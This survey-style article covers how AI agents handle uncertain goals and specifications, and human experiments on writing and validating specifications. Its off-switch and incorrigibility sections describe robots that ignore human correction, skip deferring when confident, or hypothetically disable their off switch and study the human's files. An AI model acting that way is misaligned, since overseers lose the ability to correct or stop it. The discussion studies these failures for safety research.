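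The robot that goes by averages isn't making a mistake if the 2% and the 50 are right. Planning for the worst case makes more sense when the agent doesn't trust such numbers, or when nobody could repair the damage. But it can fail because it looks for the worst case only in a finite sample from the posterior. A sample of 20 would miss the case where lava is harmful about two times in three, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 13% of the time.

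A cautious planner also needs a baseline for comparing its options. If the reward scale scores one option at zero under all the sampled weights, the planner will choose that option unless another scores above zero under every one of them. If staying still scores zero, a very uncertain robot will tend not to move.

In simulated tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements per square, as long as the written reward used those measurements directly. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

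If the manager had been picturing ordinary customer records, an agent using this method would leave records with open refund claims alone. But it would also leave alone records with a harmless new field, such as a loyalty-card number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes a simple pattern of mistakes, whereas real designers may repeat the same mistake. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

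### Acting on several formulas at once

The same uncertainty arises with temporal logic. A robot that watches people set a table may see the plates go down before the cutlery every time, which could be a rule or a coincidence. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the robot a probability distribution $P(\varphi)$ over a finite set of formulas. But it isn't obvious what it means to satisfy a distribution. Let $\sigma_\varphi$ be +1 if a run satisfies formula $\varphi$ and −1 if it doesn't. They propose four criteria:

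- Most likely formula: satisfy the one with the highest probability and ignore the rest.
- Greatest coverage: maximise $\sum_\varphi \sigma_\varphi$, which means satisfying as many formulas as possible.
- Least regret: maximise $\sum_\varphi P(\varphi)\,\sigma_\varphi$, which gives likelier formulas more weight.
- Chance constraint: keep the likeliest formulas until their probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$, then maximise the weighted sum over those alone. $\delta$ is the risk of failure the principal accepts.

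Since the probabilities add up to 1, the least-regret sum equals twice the probability that the run satisfies the true formula, minus 1. Least regret therefore maximises the chance of getting the task right.

In the dinner-table task, a robot arm places eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so they must go down in that order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders. From 30 human demonstrations, a learning program had produced 25 candidate formulas. The true one was only the fourth most likely, and the most likely one left out an ordering rule. Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria, one of them at two levels of risk:

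| Criterion | Formulas used | Successful robot runs (of 20) | Successful simulated runs (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| Chance constraint, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Chance constraint, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Least regret | 25 | 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

Using only the most likely formula, the robot failed about half the time in simulation, as one would expect if that formula didn't specify the order of two of the stacked dishes. With $\delta = 0.3$ the robot didn't consider the true formula, yet it almost never failed, presumably because the top three formulas together contained all the necessary rules. Considering more formulas made the robot slightly more reliable but less varied, and planning required more computation.

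The test did not include greatest coverage, but a toy example from the same paper, adapted here to setting the table, shows how it can differ from least regret. Suppose one formula requires a fork and no glass (probability 5%), another requires a spoon and no glass (15%), and a third requires a glass (80%). Under greatest coverage, the robot puts out the fork and the spoon, which satisfies two formulas with a combined probability of 20%. Under least regret, it puts out the glass. Shah and colleagues recommend greatest coverage when the formulas come from different experts, because each formula is then something a person actually wants, and least regret when the formulas are guesses about what one person wants.

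None of the four criteria accounts for how bad a failure would be. If the records agent gives a probability of 5% to "never delete a record with an open claim" and 95% to "delete every old record", then under least regret it deletes old records even when they have open claims. The first goal would need extra weight to reflect the damage from violating it, and these formulas have no way to add that weight, although a reward function can.

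### Games in which only the person knows the goal

So far the agent has studied a fixed text. Usually the person who wrote it is still around and can act, object or answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and parameter $\theta$, which fixes the reward function. Both players know the distribution these are drawn from, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions. The robot can do well only by finding out what the human wants, so the human gains by helping it learn.

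In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Working alone, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this would infer only that $\theta$ is below a half, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice reduces the value of her own items by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by about 4.

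The best strategies for such games are hard to compute, although the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor, and it removes the need to assume a perfectly rational human. For games that repeat many times, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient learning methods whose guaranteed reward approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

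The same setup gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. A rational human who knows $U$ stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, so compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains

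$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \ge 0.$$

Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 80% and −50 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The off switch is useful to the robot because it lets the robot benefit from what the human knows.

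This reason weakens as the robot grows more confident or the human less reliable. If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.2 and is still the best option. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting for the same human only about 8.9, so the robot goes ahead without her. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it will then accept correction but do little useful work.

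### What happens when the agent's model is wrong

The robot defers because it calculates that the human's decision carries useful information. If that calculation is wrong, the robot may lose its reason to defer just when the human most needs to step in. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of robots, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. These robots value the risky action at 2 or more whatever the human tells them about $\theta$, so they always take it. They lose 50 points when $\theta$ is 1, which happens in 5% of all games and costs an average of 2.5 points a game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot.

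An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worse under either value of $\theta$. Carey also considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 point from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the places where the switch works. Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problems as the sign error.

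Even a robot with a sound model may be able to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the human in *The Off-Switch Game* is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the human's files until it knew $U$, and then act only if $U$ was positive. In the example above, this would also be worth 8, and it would be better than waiting for a human who sometimes errs.

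Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays a debate on this point between Stuart Russell, one of the creators of assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that a robot with a slightly wrong rule for learning human goals would learn what it could from people and then pursue the wrong result, without ever having a reason to let them stop it. Russell replies that a rule for learning goals is much easier to get right than the goals themselves, just as it is easier to write a program for square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. He also argues that a robot that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually would let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agrees that learning goals is progress but does not accept that it helps with shutdown.

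Both can be right, but about different stages. The robot has reason to defer as long as the human knows something it can't learn more easily elsewhere, which may be true throughout a week's work on a customer database. That incentive gives little protection against a system that has stopped learning and settled on the wrong answer.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that errors in the robot's model easily affect both its obedience and its usefulness, and recommends approximations that err on the side of obedience. Giving the robot a richer model than the task seems to need, with extra features the human might care about, also makes it more obedient, and it still does better than a robot that blindly follows every order.

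A robot can also interpret people differently. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks. At one point the person can place a block on the side or on top. Shape A needs the side, while for shape B either move works equally well. The robot gives A a prior probability of $b$. A literal robot, which assumes that the person simply picks any good move, sees a block on the side and updates its belief in A to

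$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, the robot's updated belief in A stays below one half and it builds B. With $b = 0.3$, the belief rises only to 0.46. The person wants A but has no move that would convince the robot. A robot that treats moves as deliberate signals can reason that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, because that move is consistent only with B. It can then infer that a block on the side means A, so the person can correct it whatever its prior.

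This repairs a badly weighted prior in games where each goal has its own distinguishing move. It wouldn't repair Carey's sign error, because there the robot misunderstands the goals themselves. The person must also send the kind of signals the robot expects. Hadfield-Menell shows in a related setting that communication strategies can work perfectly when both sides share a code, and arbitrarily badly when they don't. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should, under conditions that include the robot knowing what the human has observed and the human never requesting a shutdown needlessly.

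### When a question is worth its cost

An off switch can tell the agent only whether to go ahead. A question can also tell it what to do instead. Let $U(a)$ be the value of action $a$ to the principal, and let $o$ stand for a possible answer. If the agent asks, it can choose its best action separately for each answer, so the value of the information is

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

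The agent should ask when this gain exceeds $c$, the penalty for interrupting the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Howard in 1966 and treats the user as the source of information.

Not counting the burden of asking, the expected gain from a question is never negative. The agent could always ignore the answer and follow its original plan, which is worth the same on average as not asking, so choosing the best action after each answer is worth at least as much. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this for questions that change only what the agent knows, not which actions it can take. If no possible answer would change the agent's action, the gain is zero.

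Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The right action for the true reading is worth +10, the wrong one −50, and a question costs 1. The agent's options are:

- Act on the likelier reading: $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$.
- Do nothing: 0.
- Ask, then act on the answer: $10 - 1 = 9$.

The agent should ask. Now suppose a wrong action loses only 5, perhaps because a backup exists, and a question loses 4 because the principal is in a meeting. Acting is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ and asking is worth $10 - 4 = 6$, so the agent should act, even though it is as unsure as before.

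This is why a fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" works poorly. If the agent gives its preferred reading a probability of $p$, the right action gains $g$ and the wrong one loses $l$, then acting beats asking only when $(1-p)(g+l) < c$. To act without asking, the agent would need to be more than 98.3% sure in the first case but only 73.3% sure in the second.

Which question the agent asks also matters. The records agent may be completely undecided about whether a returned parcel counts as a purchase, but the answer is worth little if only three records depend on it. The agent may gain more by asking whether to keep open refund claims, even if it is almost sure that it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a program that follows the value rule. A language model proposes possible readings of a request, simulates the answer a user would give under each, and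 estimates how much better the agent's next action would be. In one test with a small model and simulated users, REVOIR reached its best score after an average of 5.6 questions per conversation. A version that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked up to 9 and scored slightly lower. Finding out how often ordinary agents ask requires experiments.

The rule has the same weakness as assistance games. If the agent in the first case gave the second reading a probability of 0.1% instead of 20%, it would value a question at $0.001 \times 60 = 0.06$ points and never ask. The agent can't ask about refund claims if it hasn't considered that they might matter.

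Principals can also give wrong answers. If the answer in the first case is correct only 90% of the time, asking is worth 5.2 instead of 9. When the principal picks the more likely reading, the agent should act on it. When the principal picks the other reading, the agent is only 69% sure of it, so doing nothing is better than risking a loss of 50. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that asking users for facts they may not know wastes their patience.

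Sometimes the agent knows more than the person it asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) considers an agent that has read a codebase or inspected a workspace and knows of dangers its supervisor can't see. A manager asked "May I delete the old records?" will probably say yes, but would answer differently if the agent mentioned that 400 of them have open refund claims.

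Later corrections can replace questions. In the second case, suppose the principal can correct a wrong action afterwards, and the agent loses 4 points for the correction but then earns the 10 points. Acting at once is now worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5 - 4 + 10) = 8.2$, compared with 6 for asking. REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. An agent that archives records instead of deleting them can also ask fewer questions, because the manager can restore the records.

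### When several agents share one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. The model assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent can also search existing records and withdraw its question if it finds the answer there first.

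Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failures, the next search succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% and the third 10%, so at some point the agent does better to ask than to search again.

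Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking its question earlier, because the person can answer while the agent gets on with the rest. The records agent could ask about refund claims on Monday morning and spend the day on records without any. They also prove that having each agent score the urgency of its own question doesn't always produce the best order, because the best choice depends on everything else in the queue. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18 to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know, or can estimate, their chances of finding the answer themselves.

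## Experiments on people writing and reading specifications

Inverse reward design assumes that people usually write goals that work in the situations they have in mind. Experiments with temporal logic suggest that this assumption is often too optimistic, because many people write a wrong formula even for a panel with three coloured lights. People also miss faults in other people's formulas, and they write differently for an AI agent than for a colleague. Like the manager on Monday morning, none of the participants saw an agent act on a specification before they wrote or judged it.

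### Turning English into temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic. The idea came from a talk on robot planning that two computer scientists at Brown University attended. The talk's introduction to the logic contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In 2020, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another, which showed where people went wrong. The team then put the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course and to 29 researchers who already knew the logic, most of whom worked on formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check systems). In 2022, another 11 students answered similar questions while explaining their reasoning aloud.

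Participants had three tasks: put a formula into English, turn an English sentence into a formula, and judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula. A trace is a record of what is true at each moment, such as which lights are on. The two translation tasks produced these shares of wrong answers:

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
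| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Judging traces was easier. Among the 2021 students, Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 64 of 513 answers, or about 12%.

These figures overstate how often people make mistakes in general, because the researchers picked questions that people had already got wrong. The gap between reading and writing is more informative, though part of it may come from how the answers were marked. Someone who translates "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" gets credit without showing that they know what "until" means in the logic. Someone writing a formula can't rely on ambiguous English in this way, and has to supply every operator, including those that English speakers leave out.

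The operator they most often left out was "always". Errors with "always", usually an omission, appeared in 47 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas from the 2021 students. One question asked for a formula requiring that every time red is on, blue comes on at the same moment or later. The correct answer has $\mathbf{G}$ at the front:

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{red} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{blue})$$

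The arrow means "if … then". Suppose no light is on at moment 1, only the red light is on at moment 2, and no light is on after that. This trace breaks the requirement, because red came on and blue never followed. But without the $\mathbf{G}$, the formula applies only to moment 1. Red is off then, and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true when its condition is false, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the manager made this mistake with "whenever a refund claim arrives, tell me", the agent could ignore every claim that arrived after the first moment of the job.

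Another common mistake concerns "eventually". For "The Red light is on in exactly one state", several participants wrote

$$\mathbf{F}(\mathit{red} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{red}),$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment". In English, this says that at some point red is on and from the next moment it is always off. Suppose red is on at moment 1, off at moment 2, on at moment 3 and off for ever after. Red has been on twice, but the formula is true because moment 3 fits the description. The writers seem to have assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time red comes on. A correct formula has to rule out anything earlier:

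$$\neg\mathit{red}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\mathit{red} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{red})$$

If the instruction to email each customer exactly once were written in the faulty way, an agent could email each customer forty times and still satisfy it, as long as it eventually stopped. Twelve of the 2021 students and two formal-methods researchers made this kind of error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

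Readers also have trouble with "until". The formula for the customer records said that the agent deletes nothing until a backup exists. This requires the backup to happen, but many people would think the formula allows an agent that never makes a backup, as long as it never deletes anything. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake at least once.

In a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers from five surveys. Some of the questions were about a version of the logic for runs that end, as most missions do. Writing formulas was again the hardest task in every survey. Students who knew the logic got 21 to 25% of the formulas wrong, and novices 63 to 66%. Respondents from a research symposium on the finite version got 34% wrong, though some of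 them had only 15 minutes for the whole survey. Four of these 24 specialists made the "exactly once" mistake, but probably only about ten saw that question, because each answered just two of the five writing questions, chosen at random.

### Judging a formula that someone else has written

A principal who cannot write temporal logic might still be able to check it. Some researchers use programs to learn formulas from examples of behaviour, and they often argue that people can read these formulas, unlike the millions of numbers in a neural network. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of the 25 built that research into its method or tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

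Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers at MIT and others from formal-methods research groups. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot has to take a flag back to its home area without running into red opponents, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the robot in signal temporal logic, which can include distances and time limits. They had to choose one of three answers:

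- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can follow them and still lose.

For example, if the only rule is to stay two squares away from every opponent, the robot can obey it by standing still and never fetching the flag, so the third answer is correct. If the rules require the robot to reach a flag ten squares away in two steps, the second answer is correct.

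Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They received $5, plus 67 cents per correct answer and a bonus for the top score. The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version, and a decision tree whose branches represented the conditions.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. Half of the 60 rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would expect to score 50%, slightly more than the average participant.

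The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English version. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot fully explain the difficulty. Even in English, participants had to think through every route that the rules allowed. According to MIT News (2023), Siu said the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system.

Participants approved rules too readily. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the robot to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, which shows that a plan can work but not that every plan will. They also reanalysed the trace judgements from Greenman and colleagues and found that those participants had more difficulty when the trace did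 not fit the formula.

Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they were right. They were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants who described themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

The task was unusual for validation because the rules of the game are exact, so a program could have checked whether any permitted plan loses. Siu and colleagues used winning to stand for what a principal wants. In a real mission, part of what the principal wants is unwritten and unavailable to a program, so people have to do at least some of the checking.

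### Making people look for examples

If people stop at one winning plan, making them work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people in a similar game, where each person judged ten rule sets "valid" or "invalid". A control group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes for the robot that followed the rules, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked each route against the formula and rejected any that broke it.

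The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences were not statistically significant, and drawing routes took about twice as long. These figures exclude eight people who had given up on the task.

The routes people drew help explain why the exercise helped so little. When people wrongly judged a bad rule set to be valid, their routes were more likely to follow the rules than when they judged it correctly. They could apply the rules but missed the route that would lose. Three successful examples may have made a bad rule set look safer. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to reach its goal within 30 steps.

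The manager could do the same with "clean up the old customer records by Friday" by asking how an agent could cause the most trouble while following it. The manager would probably find the refund claims sooner this way than by looking at ten ordinary records. But this still relies on the manager's imagination, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having programs generate borderline cases for people to inspect.

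Hurley and colleagues did not find that people were significantly worse at judging bad rule sets than good ones. Drawing losing routes may have reduced the bias toward approval, or their study may have been too small to detect it. Their formulas were also longer, and participants chose between two answers instead of three. The bias is plausible and appeared clearly in the larger experiment, but its size probably depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

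### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

Most people who give work to an agent write in plain language and don't need the operators, but they have to decide how much to say. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 16 of the company's software engineers, researchers and designers to each describe one project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Each participant picked a project that would take a few months, such as building a musical instrument controlled by gestures or planning a major home renovation. They had 20 minutes for each version, and the study varied which version they wrote first.

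The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 words for a colleague. Both usually gave a purpose, goals and milestones. The colleague's version left open how to do the work, often with questions such as "would you be interested in…", so Petridis et al. compare it to a compass. The AI's version was more prescriptive, like railway tracks. All 16 participants specified the AI's outputs in detail, half told it which sources to use, and many set times or conditions for it to stop and report. One participant kept everything he had written for a colleague, then added orders to check in daily and never to make assumptions. He also gave the AI permission to explore, which participants never felt they had to give a person.

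Participants gave several reasons for this. They expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Participants also thought an AI would "steamroll" ahead when it ought to stop and ask, and said they shared less background knowledge with an AI than with a person. The participant with the renovation said that anyone he hired would already know to visit the planning department, so for a person he would keep only the first two paragraphs.

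Participants were reluctant to give a colleague thousands of files, but they saw no harm in giving them to an AI, because using it seemed free. This may be partly because they worked for a large technology company, where employees rarely see what the computing costs.

Giving this extra detail is nearly the opposite of mission command. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and the participants thought they had neither with an AI, so the detail was reasonable given their assumptions.

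Nobody ran the specifications, so whether it would have worked is unknown. Participants said afterwards that both versions felt complete, but this is weak evidence, because the manager's one-line instruction presumably felt complete too. Participants were experienced users of AI tools, so their expectations deserve some weight. However, they formed those expectations on older models, and the study describes their beliefs about AI without testing them.

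A longer instruction would not have helped with the refund claims, because the manager would leave them out of a 346-word instruction as easily as a one-line one. One participant admitted that people often start without a clear picture of what they want, and several wanted an AI that would ask them questions before starting. Petridis and colleagues propose that agents produce rough drafts and try a small version of the job first, but they did not test either idea.

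### Telling a robot how sure you are

A specification usually states everything as certain, even when the writer is guessing. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, tested three ways for people to tell a robot how uncertain they are. The robot has to put an umbrella in a bag but has no information about where either is, while the user has seen both in several places. The user can mark places on a map and set a probability for each with a slider, paint a heat map that is brighter where the object is more likely to be, or rank the places from most to least likely.

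All 28 participants, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried all three. The researchers told them how likely each object was to be in each place, so the experiment tested how well people could pass on a probability and not whether they could judge one. The researchers then simulated a robot that searched using what each participant had entered:

| Interface | Usability (out of 100) | Seconds taken | Errors in the order of places | Length of robot's plan |
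|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 66.6 | 152 | 1.06 | 32.3 |
| Heat map | 65.4 | 141 | 2.74 | 31.3 |
| Ranking | 76.4 | 109 | 1.23 | 40.3 |

Ranking was significantly faster and easier to use than the sliders, and the order it produced was about as accurate. Painting produced the most errors, but they did not make the robot's plans longer. Porfirio and colleagues suggest that paint leads the robot to search the whole area around a place, which makes up for small mistakes. Plans looked longest with ranking, but no difference in plan length between any two interfaces was statistically significant.

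The simulated robot visited places in order from most to least likely, so it used only the ranking of the probabilities. This made any benefit from the sliders hard to detect. Exact probabilities would matter more if the robot had to weigh a 60% chance of finding the umbrella nearby against a 70% chance of finding it at the far end of the building.

All this uncertainty is about facts, but the manager might also be unsure about an instruction and want to say "I'm fairly sure that three years without a purchase is the right cut-off, but ask me if it affects many customers". The manager can say this in plain language, and marking which instructions are guesses could help the agent choose what to ask about.

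### What makes people write poor specifications

The error with the strongest evidence is misreading operators. Students and specialists made the same mistakes in different notations, on questions about coloured lights and about a toy locomotive. Some of these mistakes came from the notation. In one version of the logic, students wrote "after" between two statements, as in English, although the language expected it before a single statement. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", and their later data suggest that this helped.

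Other errors came from shared but unstated conventions. Some writers assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula specified a change. A human reader would probably assume so too, but temporal logic lets anything change at any moment unless a formula rules it out. The English was also sometimes ambiguous. When asked to express "Blue will turn on", some participants required blue to be off first, which was a reasonable reading but not the one the researchers intended. The professionals at Google DeepMind worried about the same kind of misunderstanding and tried to prevent it by writing everything down.

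It is harder to tell a failure to imagine cases from a bias toward approval. Someone who approves a bad rule set may have searched for a losing plan and missed it, or may never have searched. The difference matters because examples of unusual cases would help someone who searched and missed the plan, while someone who never searched might first need a reason to doubt the rules. The capture-the-flag experiments can't show how common each is.

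The samples were small, too. In Hurley and colleagues' study, the group with feedback scored 5 points higher than the control group, but with about 15 people in each, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The experiment could easily have missed a sizable benefit from drawing routes. The responses of 16 professionals from one company can show what reasons people give for writing rigid instructions, but not how common those reasons are elsewhere.

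Toy tasks could understate or overstate how well people handle real specifications. A manager knows the business far better than a volunteer knows a new grid game, and may have software that checks formulas and time to consult a colleague. Months of practice might also help where one session did not. But real specifications are longer, real intentions are vaguer, and software cannot always catch a misunderstanding. Greenman and colleagues point out that a checker will find no error if the formula and the system are wrong in the same way.

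None of these participants wrote reward functions, in which experts also make mistakes. Only Porfirio and colleagues passed people's input on to a robot, and that robot was simulated. Even the sloppiest input did no clear harm there. A missing "always" could likewise be harmless if no refund claims arrive after the first moment, but if any do, the agent could lose them all. The share of wrong formulas is therefore weak evidence of how many missions would fail.

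## Experiments on people revising goals by trial and error

Someone who writes a faulty specification can try it out, see what the agent does and revise it. Designers of reward functions usually work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes the process as writing a candidate reward function, picking a learning algorithm, training an agent and, if its behaviour is wrong, changing the reward function and starting again.

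Trial and error can repair omissions in a goal. A manager who tried the records agent on a copy of the database might well notice that refund claims had vanished. But a trained agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and how well its algorithm learned from that function. A change to the reward function that improves the behaviour may have made the goal more accurate, or only easier for that one algorithm to learn.

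### A game about food and water

Booth and colleagues studied this in Hungry Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so a good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

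A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each state in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. The function [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the goal exactly, giving one point for each time step without hunger. An agent may take a long time to earn its first point with this function, so designers often add rewards for helpful actions such as quenching thirst, a practice called reward shaping.

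The researchers built reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded some that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and counted the steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting and repeated the experiment. If some reward functions were better than others regardless of the setting, their ranking should have stayed much the same. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

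| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. A tau of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the two settings put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

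Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (DDQN, PPO and A2C) on 107 reward functions. The correlations for the six pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one function, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the agent spent 232,055 steps without hunger when trained with DDQN and 107 when trained with A2C. In 30 repeat runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so luck explained only part of the original gap.

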